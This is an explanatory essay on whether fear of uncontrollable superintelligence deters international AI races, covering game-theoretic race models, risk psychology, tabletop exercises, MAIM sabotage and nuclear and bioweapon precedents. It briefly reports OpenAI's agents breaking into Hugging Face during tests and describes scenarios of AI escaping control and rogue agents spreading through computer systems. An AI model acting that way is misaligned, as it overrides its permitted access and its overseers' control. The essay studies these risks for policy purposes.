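Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ on average. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

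s = µ / (en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

When teams know only their own capability, strong teams expect to win and can take precautions, while weak ones gamble. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its capability lead over the second-best team, Δ, and the enmity between teams, e. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. This isn't worthwhile if the leader's level is Δ/e or lower, so the leader chooses Δ/e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader who is ahead by 1 can be completely safe, but one who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

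The formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. But if capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team that takes big risks is then less likely to win. Surprisingly, the model is always safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. This makes knowledge of capabilities an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's other values. For example, with an enmity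 of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's.

Every team in this model knows exactly how likely its own AI is to cause a disaster, yet two hostile teams that can see each other's capabilities still face a 42% chance of one. Fear can reduce the risk by lowering enmity (e). A team that comes to see disaster as much worse than defeat has a lower e, and halving e roughly halves the risk in the two-team cases. But because the teams cannot drop out, the model can only show fear making a race more careful, and cannot show whether fear would prevent one.

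### Does it help to know how far ahead the rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their two-state model, the state with the higher score is only more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on a number they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time with a decisiveness of 1 and 98% of the time with a decisiveness of 20.

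Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that enmity makes races more dangerous and that states which know nothing about capabilities are at least as safe as states which know only their own. They revise the finding about mutual knowledge. States that learn each other's capabilities cut safety drastically if they are close, but if they are far apart, the weaker one stops gambling with safety. When decisiveness is high, the danger from close races outweighs the benefit, so mutual knowledge makes the race more dangerous. When luck plays a larger part, a small sacrifice of safety improves a state's chances less, and mutual knowledge makes the race safer. In the case they plot, with fairly high enmity, the change comes at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time.

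Decisiveness is expected to rise as a technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work, and the American project put speed ahead of safety. If AI follows the same course, openness between rivals would be useful early on but dangerous near the end. A belief in rapid, predictable progress would also encourage states to cut corners, even if it was wrong.

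Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with Cold War cases. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States kept racing anyway. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The paper treats this as a race that secrecy made worse, because a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented it. It treats the space race as one that openness made worse, because the public launch of the satellite Sputnik revealed a close competitor. But Sputnik was launched in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, and the United States sped up after both. Its reactions to the two events are hard to separate, so the cases illustrate the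 model better than they test it.

The paper also finds that if the losing side's tests can cause a disaster too, both sides take less care, since each side's precautions then protect it from only part of the risk. This assumption looks more realistic for AI than one in which only the winner's system can cause one, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. The paper further finds that if one side minds disasters less, which it suggests is more likely of autocracies, the other side lowers its own safety level in response, so a government that fears losing control can end up behaving more like one that doesn't.

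### Why safer technology can bring more racing

If danger deters actors from racing, making the technology safer should weaken the deterrent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that actors can become so much less cautious that this outweighs the gain in safety.

In their model, two states learn about a technology. At each step, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that waits long enough learns enough to deploy without risk, though its rival may reach that point first. In one example, the enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster at each attempt. How the states behave depends on the risk of the most powerful version. The last column gives the chance that the whole race ends in disaster, calculated from the model's rules.

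| Risk per attempt, most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both deploy it immediately | About 17% |
| 19% | The leader deploys the weaker version; the laggard waits | About 10% |
| 21% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | About 4% |

Suppose researchers find a way to reduce the risk per attempt from 21% to 16%. Each deployment is safer, but the states no longer wait, and the overall risk rises from about 4% to about 17%. Even cutting the risk per attempt to 6% would leave the overall risk at about 6%, higher than before the research began. Economists use the term risk compensation for this tendency of people to take more chances when they feel better protected.

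The effect applies only to actors that the danger was restraining. When enmity is high, states deploy their most powerful version even if it is quite dangerous. They have little caution left to give up, so safety research mostly makes them safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to hold back small improvements until researchers can reduce the risk substantially, but they do not conclude that researchers should stop working on safety.

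Fear could stop deterring a government from racing while the technology was still extremely dangerous by any ordinary standard. Developers will probably improve their control of AI gradually, and a government too frightened to build superintelligence at a 21% risk may be willing at 16%. The exact numbers mean little, since they come from one example with invented settings. Stafford and colleagues also assume that states know the true risk. A state that wrongly believed its methods had improved would also become more willing to race, but its risk would not have fallen.

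The same paper finds that a state somewhat behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a fair chance of working, the laggard gambles on it, and the leader may take more risks to end the race sooner. Once the two are level, each can compete using a version of the technology that it understands. A laggard with no real chance tends to wait. Helping a laggard catch up might therefore make it more careful, but if it had no real chance before, the help might lead it to gamble.

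### The most optimistic actor decides

Actors' estimates of how dangerous the technology is differ widely, and one actor with a low estimate may be enough to start a project. The discussion so far has assumed that every actor knows the danger.

Suppose that ten governments could each build a superintelligence, and that each would do so if it thought the chance of losing control was below 10%, the threshold in the earlier LessWrong example. Suppose also that the true chance is 20%, and that the governments separately estimate it at 34%, 30%, 26%, 24%, 21%, 19%, 16%, 13%, 11% and 6%. The estimates average 20%, and nine of the governments hold back, but the one that estimated 6% builds a superintelligence.

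Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem. If each actor has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project to be worthwhile, and the N actors make their errors independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the main example, a single actor has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one actor makes it rises to about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. In the model, all of them want what is best for everyone, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, so the mistake doesn't require selfishness or bias.

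Two things make the problem smaller for AI than these figures suggest. Few actors can afford to build the most capable systems, so N is small for now, though it will grow if the technology becomes cheaper. The actors' errors are also not independent, because governments and companies read much of the same research. This makes a single outlier less likely, but if the research is misleading, they may all be wrong together. Competition makes the problem worse, because once the most optimistic actor starts building, its rivals' higher estimates of the danger may no longer be enough to restrain them.

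Bostrom and colleagues say that an actor should allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking what the project is probably worth given that everyone else has considered it and declined. In one version of their model, a lone actor should proceed if its estimate of the project's value is above 0, but an actor with three others in the same position should proceed only if its estimate is at least 1. This is good advice for an actor that recognises the situation, but a government that takes its rivals' restraint as evidence of their incompetence will not follow it.

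The physicists Joseph Rotblat and Albert Einstein both feared the atomic bomb, but they helped to bring it about because they overestimated the threat from Germany. Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He thought the discovery a threat to mankind and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that German scientists were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that the German threat was smaller than he had thought. Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take up the research, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

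### Errors of judgement

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to see other governments as more hostile, and their actions as more centrally planned, than they are. Leaders also tend to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. A state that arms out of fear therefore expects its rival to understand, and takes the rival's arming in reply as proof of aggression. In the case of AI, a government might see every release by a foreign company as a step in a national plan, while regarding its own crash programme as plainly defensive. Rendall and colleagues think something like this could happen between the United States and China, since in their view China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

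Optimism about one's own skill also matters because it creates the saviour premium. In *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* (1981), the psychologist Ola Svenson asked 161 American and Swedish students to compare their driving with the other participants'. Of those he asked about safety, 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes placed themselves in the safer half. Drivers get plenty of feedback on a familiar task, but nobody has experience of controlling a superintelligence, so actors have even less to correct a flattering opinion of their ability to do it.

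It is natural to suspect anyone who stands to gain from building AI of motivated reasoning, or believing what suits them, but this is difficult to prove in a particular case. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, say that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could the momentum of a large organisation and the continuing war against Japan. Jervis doubted that wishful thinking was as common in foreign policy as people suppose.

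There is better experimental evidence that people give too little weight to disasters they have not seen. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students the same six choices. Half read the odds, and the other half learned them by pressing buttons and watching the outcomes, as often as they wished, before making a choice that counted. In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned from experience. The typical student in the second group looked at only about 15 outcomes across both options, and someone who tries a 10% risk seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

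AI developers are mostly in the position of the students with the buttons. They have built one model after another without permanently losing control. This record would look much the same if the next, more capable model carried a 10% risk of permanent loss of control, but it still feels reassuring.

Near misses can make people more willing to take a risk instead of more cautious. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes an experiment in which people operated a simulated Mars rover. They were told that a severe sandstorm was almost certain and had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half were also told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others, though both groups correctly put the risk at 40%. Knowing about the earlier escapes made people more comfortable with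 the danger without changing their estimate of it, so a survey of risk estimates alone would have found no difference between the groups.

These experiments had low stakes, whereas a cabinet has advisers, time and much more to lose. Near misses can also prompt caution, as when OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in at Hugging Face. But the rover study suggests that several more incidents without lasting harm might make developers calmer, even if investigators concluded each time that the danger was real.

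### What people do in exercises

Nobody can observe governments deciding whether to build superintelligence, so some researchers have people role-play the decision. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players represent states, chiefly the United States and China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators described what usually happened across 43 games over four years. Races were destabilising, and players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them robust. This is roughly what one would expect in a stag hunt, though the evidence is the facilitators' impressions of games they ran themselves.

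RAND has run a larger programme of shorter exercises, with 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, according to Girven, a member of its team. Each run takes two hours and needs no preparation. RAND selects 10 to 16 participants for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. They respond to a crisis in two turns and recommend a course of action to the US president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which players learn from American intelligence that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support after crossing a threshold that it says represents AGI. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Players who stressed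 the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

In the exercise, fear of the technology went together with restraint, as the claim about deterrence predicts. But the exercise can't show that fear caused the restraint, because the players chose what to emphasise, and those who already favoured cooperation may have been drawn to the safety argument. A more informative test would give some groups a frightening technical briefing and others a reassuring one, then compare their recommendations. Even the cautious players proposed an arrangement with China rather than abstaining alone.

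Another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which the loss of control has already happened. A huge cyberattack hits the United States, and about a week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it and are spreading through the world's computer systems. The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed, and the responses they favoured for China, terrorists and rogue AI were incompatible with each other. They asked for faster analysis of AI systems, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. Slowing AI development was not among these three priorities, but this is only weak evidence that the players rejected it, because the exercise asked what the government would need in order to respond.

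The uncertainty about blame may be the more important result. Tan's prediction about warning shots depends on everyone recognising one. If a government first suspects a rival after an AI accident, the accident could intensify the race before anyone establishes the cause.

None of these games should be treated as a forecast. Smith and colleagues say that RAND uses them to find out which questions, capabilities and plans matter in a crisis, and that judging which policies are best would take many more runs. Two Moonshots opens with a Chinese crash programme already under way, so its players never decide whether to start a race. Players also face no real consequences for gambling with humanity or ceding the lead to China. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with serving senior policymakers in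 Germany, the Netherlands and France, but their scenario centred on criminals exploiting a government-backed model, so it reveals little about whether those officials would race.

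## Is this deterrence in the sense that nuclear weapons deter?

The danger of losing control of AI is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, though writers on AI sometimes argue that it should deter a race much as the danger of nuclear war deters an attack. To deter someone is to make an action unattractive enough that they decide against it, and strategists distinguish two ways of doing this. A state deters by denial when it makes the action likely to fail, for example by arming a neighbour that an enemy might invade. It deters by punishment when it threatens to leave the enemy worse off even if the action succeeds, for example through sanctions or nuclear retaliation.

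*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on AI and deterrence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists what either method needs. The unwanted action must cross a line that both sides understand and that the deterring state can monitor. That state must have the means and the will to respond, and the other side must believe that it does. The other side must also expect to lose more from the response than it hopes to gain from the action, and it must care about losses and gains in the first place. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat must also come with a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only together with "if you stop I won't", because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

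### A hazard that nobody sends

The danger of losing control of a superintelligence is a hazard rather than a threat, in that nobody issues it, nobody can withdraw it as a reward for good behaviour, and a catastrophe would also reach the states that had held back. Thin ice similarly keeps people off a lake without anyone threatening them, although it spares those who stay ashore.

A state that holds back for fear of its own AI is practising self-deterrence. Unlike ordinary deterrence, self-deterrence has the advantage of not depending on anyone's resolve. Governments often doubt that an enemy would risk its own cities to carry out a threat, but an AI can escape without anyone deciding to release it. The disadvantage is that no adversary is trying to make the danger clear, as the Soviet Union did when it paraded its missiles through Moscow for foreigners to see. A government has to judge the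 danger from its own AI by weighing technical arguments, often with advice from the people building it.

It matters even more that the harm falls on everyone, because this is why the catastrophe cancels out of the decision to deploy in Tan's model. A loss that falls only on the deployer would not cancel out, and Tan proposes creating one through legal liability. In the earlier example, where deploying first was worth 9 more than coming second, an average penalty of more than 9 on the deployer alone would reverse the choice. Tan calculates that liability equal to twice one state's loss from the catastrophe would eliminate the suicide region. No court could collect it after an extinction, but Tan expects the prospect of liability to discourage unsafe deployment beforehand, since the same failures can cause smaller accidents. It is unclear who would impose such liability on the United States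 or China.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling did describe a threat that partly resembles a hazard. An all-out attack on a nuclear-armed rival would be suicidal, so a threat to order one is hard to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling pointed out that a state can instead raise the risk of a war that neither side would choose, by letting a crisis continue in which an accident or a nervous officer might start one. This "threat that leaves something to chance" is believable because nobody has to decide to carry it out. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis escalating to nuclear war was between one in three and even.

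A government might try the same thing with AI. It could threaten to drop its safety testing and build as fast as it could unless a rival lifted restrictions on computer chips. If rushing carried a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each side lost 1,000, the rival would face an expected loss of 100. It ought to concede anything worth less than that to avoid the risk.

Threatening to rush AI development would probably work badly as blackmail. Schelling argued that a threat needs a credible promise to hold back if the other side complies. But a state that rushes might win the race, so its rival could not tell a threat from ordinary ambition and would have little reason to think that a concession would bring restraint. The risk also doesn't rise in steps that both sides can watch and reverse. Soviet ships could turn back from Cuba, but the dangerous step in AI may be a single training run that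 outsiders can't see, and conceding would not bring back a system that had already escaped. The threat would also frighten only a rival that believes AI is hard to control. Any other rival would speed up because it would conclude that its opponent might finish sooner.

In a milder and more plausible version, a leading state could refuse to slow down until others agreed to slow down with it, using the shared danger to press for an agreement. The others would still have to trust that state to keep the agreement.

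In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn took the risk to its limit by imagining a doomsday machine. A computer would set off a device deep underground, destroying all human life, if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn thought the machine would deter extremely well, because an enemy could neither doubt it nor stop it. He rejected it because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically".

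Kahn rejected the doomsday machine because it was too hard to control, and a superintelligence that nobody controls would have the same fault. But the machine would deter an enemy because it goes off only if the enemy does one particular thing, so the enemy can stay safe by not doing it. An uncontrolled AI would lack that quality, since it might cause a catastrophe whatever the enemy did.

A state that believed it controlled an AI could build something closer to Kahn's machine by giving that AI the authority to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state would accept some risk of losing control to make its retaliation more certain, and the loss of human control would help make its threat believable.

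### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The builders of the first atomic bomb also faced a possible catastrophe that no enemy was threatening. In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered physicists at Berkeley to work out how a bomb might function. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, starting a reaction that could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it would not, but Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the research at the time, and the work continued.

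Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy fusion would release in hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, using assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The losses were always larger, but only by a factor of about 1.6 at the least favourable temperature. They concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature, and added that other effects would reduce the risk further. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

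The often-quoted odds come from a later, disputed account. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible.

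The 5% median from most of the AI Impacts questions is about 17,000 times the limit Compton is said to have set. But the episode doesn't show that a larger risk would have stopped the Manhattan Project, because the physicists satisfied themselves that the danger wasn't real. They could do so because the question was narrow and the relevant physics was fairly well understood. No comparable calculation exists for the behaviour of a superintelligence, so a government can't get the same reassurance, or an equally clear warning.

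Even good physicists could misjudge how powerful a bomb would be. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert.

Germany's leaders heard a similar worry. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled in *Inside the Third Reich* (1970) that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased by the idea of turning the earth he ruled into a glowing star. Germany gave up trying to build a bomb in 1942, but Speer attributed this to the long wait for a weapon rather than to self-deterrence. The physicists could not promise one for three or four years.

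### Did nuclear winter change anyone's policy?

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published *Nuclear Winter* in the journal *Science*. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause freezing temperatures in the interiors of continents, even in summer. If they were right, the result would be almost pure self-deterrence, because a large nuclear attack could ruin the attacker's own country even if the victim never fired back.

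The best evidence that the nuclear winter finding influenced a government comes from the Soviet side. Mikhail Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that learning about it from Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act. Gorbachev took power in 1985, and he and President Reagan signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles in 1987. But he was speaking many years later, and he had other strong reasons to cut weapons, including a failing economy and the Chernobyl disaster. Although nuclear winter was probably on his mind, his statement is only weak evidence that he would have acted differently without it.

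Reagan also mentioned nuclear winter, in a 1985 interview with the *New York Times*, but he had been saying since 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In a report to Congress in March 1985, the Defense Department accepted that nuclear war could severely affect the climate, and treated this as another reason to continue its existing policies, including research on missile defence. Other scientists soon published milder estimates, which made the finding easier to disregard.

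Nuclear winter is an imperfect comparison, because restraint is probably harder with AI. Nuclear winter would result from using the weapons, so a state could fully believe in it and still build them. With AI, the danger can arise while a developer is still building and testing, so a government that takes it seriously has to give up the project and whatever economic benefits it expected.

### When a rival's fear becomes the threat

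Fear of losing control can also produce deterrence in the ordinary sense. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed in *Time* that countries agree to halt development of the most advanced AI and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A government that did not fear its own AI might still stop to avoid an airstrike.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) develops a related idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. MAIM has four steps.

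1. One state starts a project that could lead quickly to superintelligence. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help.
2. A rival decides that the project threatens its survival whether it goes well or badly. If the builder keeps control, it can dominate the rival. If it loses control, the rival may perish along with it.
3. The rival threatens sabotage, beginning with covert interference in training and moving up through cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.
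4. The builder expects this and holds back. Because each side can do the same to the other, both do.

The possibility of losing control is important to the second step. A builder's promise to use its AI peacefully won't reassure a rival that doubts the builder can control it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that even the builder's allies would have reason to worry. A rival would still have this reason to worry if superintelligence turned out to be less useful in war than its enthusiasts expect. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power safely disarm another. If he is right, a rival would have less reason to fear domination but could still fear an accident.

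MAIM also changes whose belief matters.

| | Nuclear retaliation | Losing control of one's own AI | Sabotage by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the cost? | The state under attack | Nobody | The rival |
| Can anyone call it off? | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Does a state that holds back escape it? | Usually | Only if others hold back too | Yes, if the rival can see that it has |
| Who has to believe in the danger? | The attacker | The builder | The rival, which must then convince the builder that it will act |

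### Where is the line, and who could see it?

MIRI regards the lack of a clear line that outsiders can monitor as the proposal's main weakness. Fully automated AI research is a very late point to intervene, and developers approach it gradually, as each new model takes over a little more of the work. A developer can therefore advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Developers themselves struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge from a distance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when its threat applies.

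Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test them. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Inspections could eventually support clearer limits that apply at an earlier stage.

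Ambiguity probably does deter some conduct, but the comparison with cyberattacks is limited. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, but a state's progress on AI is harder to judge from outside. AI Frontiers argues that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because of its huge data centres, its electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers. These would show that a state was building something large, but not how close it was to superintelligence or how carefully it was working, and a rival worried about loss of control needs to know both. Even OpenAI took ten days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face, though it had far better access to its own computers than any foreign intelligence service would have.

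### Would sabotage work, and would it stay limited?

Sabotage deters by denial only if it is likely to succeed. MIRI notes that developers can restart damaged training from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises MIRI's author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, stress that today's data centres are large, hot and difficult to put underground, and that the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

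A rough calculation shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a state from building superintelligence. Suppose a finished system is worth 100 to the state, the project costs 10, and the state has no fear of losing control. If sabotage stops the project 80% of the time, the state can still expect to gain 10, so it carries on. It gives up only if sabotage works more than 90% of the time. Now suppose the state sees a 30% chance that it would lose control of a finished system, which it counts as a loss of 100. The system is then worth only 40 on average, and the state gives up if sabotage works more than 75% of the time. Fear of losing control therefore makes a rival's threat of sabotage more effective, at least if the rival isn't building a superintelligence too.

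A rival that can't sabotage so reliably may also threaten punishment by attacking things unrelated to AI. In the 80% case, a further loss of more than 10 would stop a fearless builder. MIRI warns that punishment would be much more dangerous than denial because it gives both sides more ways to escalate.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised another difficulty. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if the rival carried the threat out, so it might as well continue and hope the rival doesn't act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined builder. The builder would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. They also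 doubt that any state would continue at all costs once it expected the attacks to escalate. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on the prospect of a wider conflict, because sabotage alone would leave the state roughly as badly off as giving in.

The critics most fear a wider conflict. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a saboteur can itself be deterred. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear peace rested on each side's certainty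 that it could strike back after an attack, which removed the reason to strike first. MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first on uncertain intelligence, and it gives an advantage to a builder that can finish before anyone attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that any race to superintelligence would tempt rivals to attack, and that agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections would make the temptation less dangerous. They are probably right that the temptation would exist without MAIM. But the United States and China, unlike Iran, both have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

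MAIM also depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, so its supporters discourage states from protecting them too heavily. But if a rival can get into a laboratory's computers to sabotage a model, a thief may be able to get in and steal it, and more people would then have a model they might lose control of.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, put rough odds on the argument as it would apply to an American project. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect the project to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The first two estimates imply a 42% chance of attacks that cause a serious delay, and all three imply about a 17% chance that such attacks happen and the United States refuses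 to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they make deterrence look only slightly more likely than a dangerous confrontation.

Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make their societies and computer systems resilient enough that neither has to fear a sudden defeat. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience and draw on the developments that steadied the Cold War. Such a policy could make a surprise attack less tempting. Mazarr's plan includes work on controlling AI, but his suggestion to disperse, hide and harden AI infrastructure could make an accident worse. A system running on such infrastructure would be harder to shut down, possibly even for its owner.

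## Did fear of uncontrollable effects end biological weapons programmes?

In November 1969 the United States gave up a working arsenal of biological weapons. President Richard Nixon explained the decision partly by saying that the effects of such weapons might be impossible to control. The decision is therefore a closer precedent for the claim about AI than nuclear winter, which never led a state to abandon its weapons. The papers behind it, most of which are now public, suggest that the worry about control was real but would probably not have been enough without several other reasons. The Soviet Union drew the opposite conclusion about the same kind of weapon.

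### The review of 1969

The American biological weapons programme grew out of fear of a rival. Germany began research in the early 1930s, but Hitler took little interest and the work never produced a practical weapon. Britain still feared a German attack and started an offensive programme in 1934, and Canada and the United States followed during the war. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control scholar, recounts this history in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of a book by Ed Regis. The Allies were racing against a German effort that barely existed, as they were with the atomic bomb. Bureaucratic momentum and fear of covert attack kept the American programme going for more than two decades after Germany's defeat.

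In April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected public criticism of them to grow. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered one in May. Tucker and the historian Erin Mahan reconstruct the debate in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). The president's scientific advisers stressed that the weapons were unpredictable, and worried that living agents might contaminate an area for a long time or mutate after release. One Pentagon office doubted that the weapons had much military use. But the paper on military options, which reflected the views of the armed forces, described them as reliable and controllable.

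By October the doubters were winning. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged Kissinger to accept the scientists' recommendation that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. In a summary for a meeting on 30 October, the National Security Council staff called biological agents unreliable and also "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining the effects even to a large target area. Kissinger's notes for the same meeting, published by the Office of the Historian as *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, describe the weapons' effectiveness and controllability as "admittedly questionable". Both documents were top secret, so officials had not invented the concern about control for the public.

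The armed forces had not conceded the point, however. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the options paper that went to the National Security Council in November. The paper listed uncertain control as an argument against keeping lethal biological weapons, but included a footnote that tests had shown control to be possible in anything short of a strategic attack. The footnote looks like a compromise between offices that still disagreed.

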